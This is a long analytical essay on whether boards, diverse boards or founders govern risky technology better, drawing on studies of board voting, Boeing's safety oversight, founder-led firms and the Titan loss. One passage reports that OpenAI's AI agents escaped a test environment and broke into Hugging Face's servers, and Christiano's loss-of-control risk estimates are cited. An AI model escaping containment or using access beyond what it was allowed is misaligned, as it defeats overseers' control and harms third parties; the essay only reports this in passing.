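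### Two cases from AI companies in 2026

In September 2026, just after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs.

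By November Christiano's estimate was higher. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano also said AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and that few people shared this view.

Christiano's dissent differs from that in the Chinese records because he was not objecting to a particular board decision. It could still have a similar effect by alerting governments, customers and employees, who can put pressure on the company in ways that one director can't. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not describe anyone's position. Outsiders can't easily tell whether his warnings have changed any decision. His case does show that a director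 of an AI company can disagree in public and remain on the board for at least two months.

Employees have less protection. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation of the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator brought in by OpenAI.

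OpenAI said it had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR.

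The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article critical of OpenAI, quotes Balesni as saying the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In Wang's case, OpenAI said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

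In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press or going beyond their jobs in their outside contacts. They wrote that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They also wrote that Wang had asked the IT department to remove her access to the recruiting email account, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

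OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to protect confidential information, including from well-meaning staff, and security failures are one of the dangers Christiano warned about. But the letter's main worry applies whichever account is true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had left their former colleagues unsure what was allowed and afraid to speak.

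If that is right, OpenAI's board would become less reliable even with the same directors. Suppose only two employees know about a serious flaw, and each has a 60% chance of reporting it. The board then has an 84% chance of hearing about it. If fear halves each employee's chance of reporting the flaw, the board's chance falls to 51%.

### Procedures that invite dissent

Boards can bring out disagreement simply by having directors write down their opinions privately before they meet. This could have helped the Dutch directors who mostly followed their group's initial majority. But in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned what the others preferred paid less attention to the facts and were less likely to find the best option. The chair should therefore share everyone's reasons first and reveal their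 preferences only after the board has discussed those reasons.

Written minority opinions help most when the dissenters don't make the final decision. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to send a page to the officials who did, those officials would at least have known about the dispute. NASA now has a formal process for taking unresolved disagreements to higher levels of management. At an AI company, a rule that every director must receive the head of testing's own opinion unedited would do much the same. Writing also makes dissenters state their evidence, which makes it easier to tell a serious warning from a habitual objection. But people who expect regulators or courts to read their opinions may write them mainly to protect themselves.

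The Chinese records give some support for protecting directors from dismissal, since those who could not be reappointed dissented more. A single long term without reappointment would give every director that freedom, though it would also make a poor director harder to replace. For employees, a company could require its board's safety committee to review the dismissal of any safety researcher before it takes effect. The company could still dismiss someone who had leaked secrets, but the executives whose plans the researcher had criticised would no longer decide alone. Korbak and colleagues ask for a simpler measure: a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

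A founder can use nearly all of these procedures too. A founder who asks six directors for their honest opinions, and goes ahead only if at least six of the seven people, including the founder, are in favour, would be exactly as reliable as an equally able board with a six-vote threshold. Asking for those opinions and then ignoring them would not make the founder any more reliable.

Boards can ignore dissent as well. Under a simple majority rule, three directors out of seven cannot block a proposal unless they persuade a fourth, and the Chinese boards passed most of the proposals that somebody opposed. But if a board's rules require six of the seven votes, two directors can stop a release. A founder with full control can promise to follow the same rule and then abandon it when two directors object.

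## Do real boards, and diverse ones in particular, decide better?

The Chinese voting records show how rarely directors oppose a proposal, but not what they said before they voted. Minutes would show that, though companies almost never let outsiders read them. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained a year of complete minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes date from between 2007 and 2009 and cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 decisions and updates in them by hand.

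The directors had only one option to consider in 99% of decisions. They voted wholly or partly against the chief executive 2.5% of the time, and 3.3% of votes were not unanimous. But they asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on 8.1%, usually by amending a proposal and sometimes by replacing it. In 63% of meetings, they asked for more information, took some initiative or voted against the chief executive at least once.

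About two thirds of the issues were supervisory, such as accounts, audits, contracts and pay, and only 1% concerned strategy. One board spent two meetings working out which employees should get a company car and what type. At another company, the chief executive chose a major new business partner and then told the directors, who voted only on the legal papers two meetings later. A board could likewise learn about the release of an AI model only after the chief executive had decided on it.

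### Rubber stamp or settled beforehand?

A board that agrees with the chief executive 97.5% of the time may be willing to approve almost anything, or it may have made its objections earlier, so that only acceptable proposals reach a vote. The voting record could look the same either way. Suppose the directors would reject 20 of every 100 plans that a chief executive has in mind. If the chief executive foresees 18 of those rejections and drops the plans, 82 reach a vote and the directors reject two of them, or 2.4%.

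The minutes contain some evidence for both explanations. Directors often disagreed in discussion, but those in the minority then voted with the majority. Two boards wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One told its chief executive to draw up a new budget. At the other, the chief executive replied that the demand came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget.

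Boards also used their power outside formal votes. One chief executive stopped giving the directors the company's operating figures after those figures had deteriorated badly. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that they needed a replacement, and several told the chief executive, who then found another job. The company publicly thanked the chief executive for a significant contribution. At least two of the four chief executives who left during the study did so under similar pressure, though outsiders would have thought they left voluntarily. Directors who seem passive may therefore have more influence than their voting record shows, but in this case they took a long time to use it.

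Each extra director at a meeting was associated with a 20% higher likelihood of disagreement with the chief executive and a 28% higher likelihood of a split vote. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest that chief executives may find it harder to win over a large board before it meets, which supports the idea that much of the persuasion happens then.

Even if it does, settling matters in advance isn't as good as discussing them together. A chief executive who answers each director's doubts in a separate phone call may satisfy all of them, but the directors never hear one another's reasons. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups went wrong because members didn't share facts that only they knew, and private persuasion can also keep directors from sharing what they know.

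### What a single option does to independence

When management brings only one proposal, all the directors start from the same description of it, written by people who want it approved. That weakens the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

Seeing only one option also limits directors, even if their judgement is perfect. If the chief executive brings the best available plan 70% of the time, a board that can only approve or reject it will end up with the best plan at most 70% of the time. To do better, directors must send the plan back or suggest another.

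Directors are partly responsible for this. Those in the Israeli study who asked for alternatives usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. When one board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions that would greatly change the company's results, the directors at first refused and told the people who disagreed to settle it. They made the choice only after several months, when nobody else would.

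The boards were also least assertive about the business itself. They voted at least partly against the chief executive on 4.5% of questions about staff and benefits, but on only 1% of business questions. Whether to release a product is a business question, although the minutes can't show whether directors would treat a dangerous product differently.

These companies were unusual in some ways. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 a meeting, and reappointment did not depend on how well the directors or the company did. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active. But older interview studies of large American companies describe similar deference, so the Israeli boards were probably not extreme.

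### Women on boards and company performance

If most boards judge a single proposal from the same papers, more varied directors might at least read them differently. Researchers have mostly tested this by counting women, because companies publish directors' names but not how they reason. *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance* (Post and Byron, 2015) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 140 earlier studies, covering about 90,000 companies in 35 countries, according to Lehigh University's *Gender diversity a plus for corporate boards*.

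Companies with more women on their boards had slightly higher accounting returns, meaning profits relative to the company's assets or shareholders' investment. Carrier Management (2014), an insurance trade publication, reported that Post and Byron found no direct link with market performance, but the relationship was positive in countries with high gender equality and negative in countries with less.

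The average correlation between the share of women on a board and company performance was very small. Another meta-analysis, of 20 peer-reviewed studies and 3,097 companies, found a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.07 would mean that the share of women on boards accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in company performance (0.07² = 0.0049). Boards in those studies had eight members on average and 14% were women, or about one woman per board, so the results are weak evidence about boards with equal numbers of men and women.

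*The Business Case for Women Leaders*, a meta-analysis that also included chief executives and senior managers, covered 117,639 organisations and called the findings equivocal. Gomoryova (2024) criticised the main earlier meta-analyses for not dealing thoroughly with publication bias. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and combining even 140 studies doesn't help much if those with unremarkable results are missing.

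A correlation near zero is also evidence against the opposite view, that appointing women makes companies perform noticeably worse.

### Separating cause from selection

Companies choose their directors, so having women on the board can correlate with company performance even if those directors change nothing. A profitable company may find it easier to recruit women, and a large company may face more pressure to appoint them. Bayly, Breunig and Wokker (2023) reviewed the research and found that most regression studies showed only correlation. Among those that dealt with this problem convincingly, negative and statistically insignificant results were more common than positive ones.

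One way to deal with this is to find something that affects who joins a board but should have no other effect on the company. Economists call this an instrument. In a 2009 study of American companies, Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira used male directors' connections to women through other boards. Companies with these connections were more likely to appoint a woman, and the connections should not affect profits in any other way.

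Adams and Ferreira found that women attended board meetings more reliably than men and were more likely to join the committees that monitor management. Men's attendance was also better on boards with more women. When a company's shares did badly, a board with more women was more likely to replace the chief executive. But the average effect on company performance was negative, mainly because of companies with few takeover defences. They argued that shareholders already had strong influence over those companies, so more monitoring could be too much.

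This result complicates using profit to measure a board's judgement, because a board that questions management more closely might be worse for profits but better at stopping a dangerous release. The data include no dangerous releases, so they can't show whether such a board is better at stopping them.

The finding on monitoring also has a rival explanation. American boards with more women also had more directors who lived far from headquarters. Later research, which used direct flights between cities to separate the two effects, found that most of the apparent effect of women directors on chief executives' pay and dismissal disappeared after allowing for distance. Distant directors may rely more on share prices and other hard figures because they hear less informally. If so, some of the toughness came from directors' distance rather than their sex.

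A change in the law offers another kind of test, because it can push companies to appoint directors they might not have chosen. Shakeel and Khawaja, in *Gender diversity in corporate boards and firm risk-taking*, studied Pakistani companies after the Companies Act 2017 brought more women onto boards. The companies' borrowing fell relative to their size, and their earnings became steadier. Their investment efficiency and the share-price movements specific to each company did not change significantly. Laws like this reduce the selection problem but don't remove it, since other things in the economy can change at the same time.

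The best-known business claims about diversity come from the consulting firm McKinsey, which has reported since 2015 that companies with more diverse executives are more likely to have above-average profits. In 2024, Jeremiah Green and John Hand published an attempt to reproduce its results on ethnic diversity with data on the large American companies in the S&P 500. They found no statistically significant relationship between the ethnic diversity of executives and any of their measures of financial performance. They also pointed out that McKinsey had measured profits over the years before it measured diversity, so success could have led to diversity instead of the other way round. McKinsey studied executives, but people often cite its reports in arguments about boards.

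### A wider measure of diversity

Sex is a poor stand-in for diversity of judgement. In *Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies* (2018), Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker built an index from six characteristics of directors: sex, age, ethnicity, education, financial expertise and breadth of experience on other boards. They applied it to about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2014.

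The study tested two opposite predictions. The economist Kenneth Arrow's work suggests that people who differ will quarrel and make erratic decisions, while Sah and Stiglitz's suggests that they will restrain one another. The results favoured the second prediction. Companies with more diverse boards had less volatile share prices, borrowed less, paid higher dividends and changed their policies less from year to year. No single kind of diversity explained the results.

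The caution did not extend to research and development. Companies with diverse boards obtained more patents for each dollar they spent on it. These companies also performed better and had higher market values than similar companies with less diverse boards. Bernile and colleagues found no sign that diverse boards had more conflict, but they measured conflict only by how often directors left or missed meetings, a measure they call crude.

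Bernile and colleagues used the diversity of directors living a nonstop flight from a company's headquarters as an instrument for the diversity of its board. People are more willing to join a board they can reach easily, so a company near an airport with flights to many different places has a more varied group to choose from. Airlines don't choose routes to make a particular company more cautious, so the researchers compared companies by the board diversity predicted from this pool. They concluded that diversity itself lowered risk.

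That is stronger evidence than a plain correlation, but the instrument isn't perfect. Cities with many flights also tend to be larger and richer, with more varied managers, employees and customers, and any of these could affect how much risk a company takes. The finding about distance suggests another problem, because flight routes also affect how far away directors live.

Bernile and colleagues also found that diversity reduced risk less when markets were turbulent. They compare a uniform board to a dictator, who can react quickly. The finding suggests that diverse boards lose part of their advantage in a crisis, when the choice between a board and a founder may matter most, though there is little other evidence of this from real companies.

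Three of the six characteristics are rough measures of how directors think. A lawyer, a banker and an economist who have each served on several boards would make a board look varied on this index, even though none of them may be able to judge the quality of a safety test. Bernile and colleagues oppose making diversity compulsory because they think lawmakers would be unlikely to pick the kinds that help.

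### What Boeing's board asked about safety

Independent directors are supposed to judge management's plans more objectively. But among Australian companies, the average correlation between a board's independence and financial performance is almost zero. Independence gives directors less reason to excuse a risk, but it doesn't make them better at seeing it. This can matter when the risk is technical, as at the aircraft maker Boeing, whose board changed greatly between one accident and the next.

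Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight software pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing's stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) describes what the board did, based largely on the company's own records. The court had to accept the stockholders' version of events at that stage of the case, which never went to trial.

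According to that account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the full board did not discuss it regularly. Management had no set duty to report to the directors about safety, and employees had no reliable way to get safety complaints to them. The directors first discussed the first crash together on 23 November, 25 days after it happened, in an optional telephone call. Before the second crash, they considered a board investigation of the aircraft but decided to wait for the regulators. They did not set up a safety committee until after the second crash.

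The main fault here was that the directors had made no arrangement for hearing the warnings, not that they weighed them badly. Replacing half the directors with people of different backgrounds would have put safety on the agenda only if one of the newcomers had insisted on it.

The court let the central claim go ahead, and the two sides settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, to be paid to the company. As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and to separate the roles of chief executive and board chair. An independent board safety committee would oversee Boeing's products and receive regular reports.

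### The same board after the reforms

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX as the plane climbed through 15,000 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Stockholders sued again, and the same judge, Morgan Zurn, heard the case.

Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, described a very different board, which discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The members of its safety committee were all independent and had extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and received reports on recent incidents, defective parts from suppliers, debris left in aircraft, and what employees had reported through a confidential channel.

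| | Before the crashes of 2018 and 2019 | Before the 2024 accident |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee responsible for aircraft safety | None | Independent directors with relevant expertise |
| Safety on the full board's agenda | Not regularly | At every meeting |
| First discussion among directors after the accident | 25 days later, in an optional call | Within a day, in the safety committee |

The accident happened because Boeing's workers left four bolts out of the door plug. The aircraft's body had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets, and the workers had to take out the bolts and open the plug to replace the rivets. Nobody working that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without recording that they had removed the bolts, and nobody inspected the work.

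The directors already knew about several of the conditions that made this possible. Managers had told them about defects from Spirit, the loss of experienced workers during the pandemic, and poor record-keeping, and described plans to deal with each. In October 2023 the board approved $100 million to support Spirit. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), a law firm's note on the ruling, the court also noted that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

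Zurn dismissed the claims in August 2026. The legal test was whether the directors had acted in bad faith, so the ruling doesn't establish that they judged the risks well. Under Delaware law, even gross negligence would not have made them liable for failing in their oversight. Zurn found that much of what they had read was unrelated to the causes of the accident, and that none of it was a warning of continuing violations of the law or of a coming disaster.

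The reforms gave the directors more information and made them respond faster. The safety committee met again five and seven days after the accident, and some of its members were due to join an inspection of the factory that took place the following week. But even expert directors can't notice four missing bolts if the people who removed them wrote nothing down. An AI company's directors would have the same problem if an engineer switched off a safeguard during testing and forgot to record it. They could ask how the company would find out about such a mistake, and have someone outside the project check.

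One accident isn't enough to conclude that the expert board failed. Two crashes under the older board killed everyone on the planes, while the accident under the newer board killed nobody. That difference doesn't prove the newer board succeeded, because the directors had no influence over where the panel came off or who was sitting near it. Regulators later listed 97 alleged failures to comply with their rules at Boeing and Spirit, and federal investigators called the problems systemic.

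### Profit, volatility and rare disasters

The large studies of diversity rely mostly on profits and share prices, which are poor measures of how well a board judges rare and severe harm. Volatility seems more relevant because it concerns risk, but sudden rises in the share price increase it just as sudden falls do, and most of it comes from ordinary news.

Even a disaster that costs shareholders money barely affects share-price volatility measured over a long period. Suppose a company's shares typically move by 2% a day for company-specific reasons, and also fall by 30% in a single day once in nineteen years, the length of Bernile and colleagues' sample. The fall raises their average daily volatility from 2% to about 2.05%. A diverse board that reduced everyday movements by a tenth would therefore look much safer than a uniform one, even if it did nothing to prevent the disaster.

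A company's profits can reflect some of the harm it does to outsiders. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation, so at least part of the harm appeared in its accounts. Investigators could trace each crash to a particular aircraft and its maker. But if criminals use an AI model in an attack, it may be impossible to tell which model they used.

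Bernile and colleagues' finding that varied boards are more restrained is encouraging, but it applies mainly to debt, dividends and ordinary business risk. A better test would be to give real boards the evidence from past safety decisions, some where the danger was real and some where it wasn't, and count both missed dangers and false alarms. Coffeng and colleagues' experiment with Dutch directors came close, but the directors were choosing a manager. For dangerous technology, researchers would also need to include cases where the board papers left out the crucial fact, and record whether any director asked for it.

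## How well do companies controlled by their founders do?

Founders who still run large companies know them unusually well. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) covers 2,327 large American companies between 1992 and 2002, of which 361 had a founder as chief executive at some point. On average, the founders had been in the job for 16 years and owned 11% of their companies' shares, compared with 6 years and 2% for other chief executives.

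Much of the case for founder control rests on how long founders have run their companies and how long they expect to stay. Someone who has run a company for 16 years has seen which of its forecasts came true and can often tell when a report leaves something out. A founder who expects to be in charge in ten years will also have to deal with any harm that appears slowly, whereas a director may have left by then.

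A founder can also carry out a plan that works only if all its steps are completed. Suppose a board delays a release in spring so that engineers can build better safeguards, but a slightly different majority releases the model in summer before the safeguards are ready. The company has delayed the release for almost no benefit. A founder who had decided to wait could have kept to the plan, and everyone would have known whom to blame if it failed.

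Sonnenfeld and Tian, who study company leadership at Yale, argue that a controlling founder has both the votes and the motive to hold a hired manager accountable. Critics of modern corporations have worried since the 1930s that scattered shareholders can't supervise a manager who owns no stock. Sonnenfeld and Tian also argue that founders still care about the company when their stake shrinks from 51% to 45%, because most of their wealth and reputation depends on it. They think founder control suits industries that must commit huge sums years ahead, including AI.

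### Who supervises the founder?

The accountability argument works best when a founder supervises somebody else. If the founder is also the chief executive, nobody provides the oversight that critics feared was missing. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, objects that "Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk." A founder whose stake falls from 51% to 45% is also an easy case. Bebchuk and Kastiel were worried about founders who own 10% or 5% of the company, and so bear little of the cost when they block a change that would help everyone else.

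Sonnenfeld and Tian accept that founder control can go badly wrong. Their warning signs include ageing founders who refuse to leave, founders who spend company money on themselves, and unqualified heirs. They want investors to judge each founder's character and record instead of applying one rule to every company. This is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to buy shares. But most of these signs appear years after the founder has secured control, when the other shareholders can do little except sell.

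According to Morningstar, between 79% and 92% of independent shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have recently supported proposals to end dual-class shares, an arrangement in which one class carries more votes than another. Average support for governance proposals was about 30%. These votes strongly suggest that investors are unhappy about being overruled, but they don't prove that founder control harms the companies, since shareholders would naturally like more say.

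### Do founders get better results?

Fahlenbrach tested a strategy of investing equal amounts each July in every company in the sample with a founder as chief executive. It would have earned 8.3% a year more than expected from the companies' size, recent returns and other standard characteristics. After further adjustments for factors such as industry and the chief executive's shareholding, the advantage was 4.4%.

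Founders spent up to 22% more on research and development than other chief executives. They also made more acquisitions within their own industries, as one would expect of people who know one business well. In companies where a founder handed over to someone else, market value relative to assets was about 13% higher under the founder than under the successor.

These results are impressive, but Fahlenbrach could not fully explain them and wondered whether they were specific to the long boom of the 1990s. An earlier study of 47 founder-run companies between 1980 and 1991 found no overall effect.

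Founders might also look good because they stay when business is going well. To account for this, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2009), in *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance*, used the number of people who founded the company and the proportion of them who had died as instruments for whether a founder was in charge. They still found that founders improved performance. They also found that founders were more likely to step down after unusually good results, as well as after unusually bad ones. The evidence is thin, however, because a founder had been chief executive at only 50 of the 321 companies in a 2005 version of the paper.

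*Til Death Do Us Part* (2022), however, lists several studies in which founders made performance worse. The 2005 version of Adams and colleagues' paper also describes research from 1985 which found that share prices tended to rise when a founder died suddenly. Investors may have welcomed the end of the founder's control even if they valued the founder's work, because a founder's death can break up a large block of votes and make a takeover possible.

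That distinction matters because most of this research is about founders as chief executives, not founder control. Only 14% of the founders in Fahlenbrach's sample owned more than a quarter of their company's shares. Unless they had supervoting shares, most of the others could have lost a shareholder vote, and non-founders succeeded a third of all the founders before the study ended. The results are a good reason for a board to want a founder in charge, but a much weaker reason to take away the board's power to dismiss one.

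### Dual-class companies as they age

Research on dual-class companies comes closer to testing the effect of control itself. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compared American companies with one and two classes of shares from 1980 to 2019. When they first listed, dual-class companies had higher valuations on average, and some evidence suggests that this reflected their founders' vision and skill. The premium tended to fade as the companies aged, possibly because founders gradually sell shares while keeping their votes, and so bear less of the cost of their decisions.

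Companies with two classes of shares may also differ from other companies in other ways. To account for this, Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, used 52 years of American data to compare changes at companies that switched between one share class and two with changes at other companies over the same period. Valuations rose after companies adopted dual-class shares, then declined. Innovative output also rose and stayed higher.

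The lasting increase in innovation is some of the best evidence for Sonnenfeld and Tian's view that control protects long-term research. But Kim and colleagues also found that mature dual-class companies adjusted their investment less in response to new opportunities. Investors paid more for voting shares as these companies aged, which suggests that control had become more valuable to whoever held it.

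Critics often propose a sunset clause, which turns supervoting shares into ordinary ones after a set number of years. Sonnenfeld and Tian reply that no rule can predict when a founder will become less effective. They looked at the ten dual-class companies that had performed best over the past two decades. In more than half, the controller had stayed for over 20 years, and all of those controllers had done better after their first decade than during it.

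Sonnenfeld and Tian chose these companies because they had done well recently. If a controller took over thirty years ago, the first ten years fall before the period used to choose the companies, and the last twenty fall within it. The later years would therefore probably look better even if the controller had learned nothing from experience.

Sonnenfeld and Tian also ask readers to imagine a sunset clause stripping Warren Buffett of control of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway in 1975. But Berkshire had only one class of shares until 1996, so Buffett had no extra votes for the clause to remove. Even where a founder does have extra votes, a sunset clause would remove only those votes, and shareholders who admired the founder could keep the founder in charge.

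### The founders who failed

Choosing companies by their success is an example of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by its surviving members. If 1,000 founders with no special talent each make ten bets at even odds, about one of them will win all ten. That founder will be rich and famous and will probably have a convincing explanation for the wins, while hardly anyone will study the other 999.

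The bias overstates founders' performance most if their results really are more extreme. Suppose half of all founder-run companies double in value and half lose everything, while half of other companies gain 20% and half lose 20%. Both groups average zero. If a researcher studies only companies that still exist, the founder-run companies will appear to have gained 100% on average, while the others will still average zero.

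Fahlenbrach's study avoids part of this problem. The imaginary investors bought shares using only what was public at the time, and their returns included the losses when a company later left the stock exchange. Of the 372 founders in the sample (some companies had two in succession), 14 ran companies that left because of bankruptcy or a breach of listing rules. But a company entered the sample only once it was large, so the results are little help in deciding whether to trust a founder at the start.

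Adams and colleagues' 2009 study is more exposed to survivorship bias. Its earlier version took companies from the 1998 Fortune 500 list and looked back to 1992, so a founder whose company collapsed in 1995 would not appear in it. Leaving out such failures could account for some of the founders' advantage.

### A wider range of results

In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005), the same three economists had already examined how far apart the best and worst results are, which matters more for reliability. They reasoned from Sah and Stiglitz's work that when several people must agree, their errors partly offset one another, whereas someone deciding alone has no one to moderate their mistakes or their best ideas.

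They studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999 and used three signs that a chief executive was powerful:

- The chief executive had founded the company.
- No other manager sat on the board.
- The chief executive was also chairman and president, or was chairman of a company with no president or chief operating officer.

Having a founder as chief executive made the clearest difference to how much share prices moved. After allowing for company size, age, debt, industry and other factors, unexpected monthly movements were about 18.5% larger at these companies. They were about 4.6% larger when the chief executive was the only manager on the board. Whether the chief executive held several titles made no significant difference by itself.

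Companies with powerful chief executives did not do worse on average. The fifth of companies whose chief executives had the most power included both the best and the worst performers, and average returns varied about twice as much among them as among the fifth whose chief executives had the least. The sample left out companies that had failed before 1998. This should have made founders look less erratic than they were, so survivorship probably doesn't explain the wider variation.

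A chief executive's power had almost no effect on the variability of returns in industries where regulation or heavy equipment left managers few choices, but all three kinds of power affected it in industries where managers had more freedom. Developers of new AI models probably belong in the second group.

Adams and colleagues found no link between variability in company performance and whether the chief executive helped to choose the directors. They suggest that boards may leave most decisions to senior managers, so that other executives restrain a chief executive more than outside directors do. If so, a founder who keeps a strong second-in-command on the board might be safer than one who has a board of distinguished outsiders.

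### When failures can't be undone

A wide range of results can be an advantage if a company can stop failing projects early. Suppose each of a cautious company's projects is equally likely to gain or lose 10, and each of a bold founder's is equally likely to gain or lose 30. If every project must run to the end, both average zero. If failing projects can be stopped after losing only 2, the cautious company gains an average of 4 per project and the founder gains 14. This is why investors in new companies often like founders who take large risks.

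The advantage disappears when nobody can stop the failure. Suppose the results of a company's decisions follow a bell curve, and a result at least three standard deviations worse than average is a disaster. About one decision in 740 would end in disaster. If a founder's results have the same average but are spread a fifth more widely, results that bad happen about once in 160 decisions. To bring the rate back down to one in 740, the founder's typical decision would have to be better than about 73% of the first company's decisions.

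Share prices are a poor guide to this kind of disaster, and real results don't follow a neat bell curve. But the calculation shows that a founder can be as good as a board on average, or somewhat better, and still cause several times as many disasters, so "no worse on average" isn't reassuring when a decision can't be reversed.

### Powerful chief executives who play safe

*CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns* (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that when companies announced takeover bids, those with more powerful chief executives had smaller share price gains and smaller losses. The study covered 3,180 American bids announced between 1996 and 2023, and measured the buyer's share price movement over the five days around each announcement. An increase of one standard deviation in its index of chief executive power was associated with gains that were 5.7% smaller and losses that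 were 5.1% smaller. This effect is modest, since if the typical movement were 5%, the difference would be less than 0.3 percentage points.

Gong and colleagues think these chief executives turned down risky deals because a failed takeover is very visible and could get them fired. The effect was stronger during the financial crisis that began in 2008, when chief executives had more to fear.

This contradicts the earlier finding less directly than it seems to. Gong and colleagues' index of chief executives' power gave points for chairing the board, long service, strong takeover defences, a board with few independent directors, and a large board, but not for being a founder. A large board could make a company more cautious because more people have to agree, as Sah and Stiglitz argued, rather than because the chief executive is powerful.

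The two studies also describe different uses of power. Gong and colleagues treat the chief executive as an extra gatekeeper who can reject a deal that the board might have accepted. Adams and colleagues had in mind someone who can push a decision through despite opposition. A founder who can only block a release adds one more required approval, but one who can order a release doesn't need anyone else's approval. And if powerful managers are careful because they fear dismissal, a founder whom nobody can dismiss has less reason to be careful.

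*Powerful CEOs in uncertain times* (Zheng, 2022) gives founders stronger support. In a sample of 2,732 American companies, boards became less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives when their industries were in turmoil. Companies with powerful chief executives performed at least as well as others during the turmoil, and those executives' pay advantage did not grow, so the boards probably kept them because they were useful.

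The stock market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was a clearer test, because companies had no time to change their leaders. Between 20 February and 20 March 2020, companies whose chief executive also chaired the board had returns 2.8% higher than the rest. Founder-led companies also did better. Zheng found no such difference in the same weeks of 2019.

Faster decisions seem to be part of the explanation. The drop in dismissals appeared only at companies whose directors sat on many other boards and so had less time to approve decisions. This fits Bernile and colleagues' finding that diverse boards reduce risk less when markets are turbulent, and it supports letting a founder withdraw a dangerous model immediately. It is weaker support for letting a founder release one. The pandemic was an external event, and few chief executives had a personal stake in believing the virus was harmless,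 whereas a founder who has spent years on a model may want to believe it is safe.

### The loss of the Titan

On 18 June 2023, the submersible *Titan* imploded on its way down to the wreck of the *Titanic*. All five people on board died, including Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, which built the submersible. The US Coast Guard's investigators concluded in their August 2025 report that OceanGate could have prevented the accident.

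*Titan*'s hull was mostly carbon fibre, an unusual material for a vessel carrying people to such depths, and OceanGate chose not to have an independent body certify it. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, inspected the vessel, reported serious safety problems and wanted proper tests of the hull. OceanGate dismissed him. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he dropped the complaint later that year as part of a settlement.

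The Coast Guard found that OceanGate had used firings and the threat of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. It also criticised officials' slow response to Lochridge's complaint, and thought that if they had acted early, the company might have followed the rules or given up its plans.

*Titan* then reached the wreck about a dozen times in 2021 and 2022. As it surfaced from a dive in July 2022, the people on board heard a loud bang. The hull's sensors gave different readings afterwards. According to the Coast Guard, OceanGate should have analysed the readings and acted on them. Instead, the company did no preventive maintenance and stored the vessel badly over the winter.

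Rush had several of the qualities that defenders of founder control admire. He trained as an engineer, pursued the same goal for more than a decade, and risked his life by piloting *Titan* himself. His case shows that a founder's personal responsibility can't protect anyone from a danger the founder doesn't believe in.

Early success may have made the danger harder to believe. But a dozen safe dives are weak evidence that the next one will be safe, especially when damage to the hull can build up from dive to dive.

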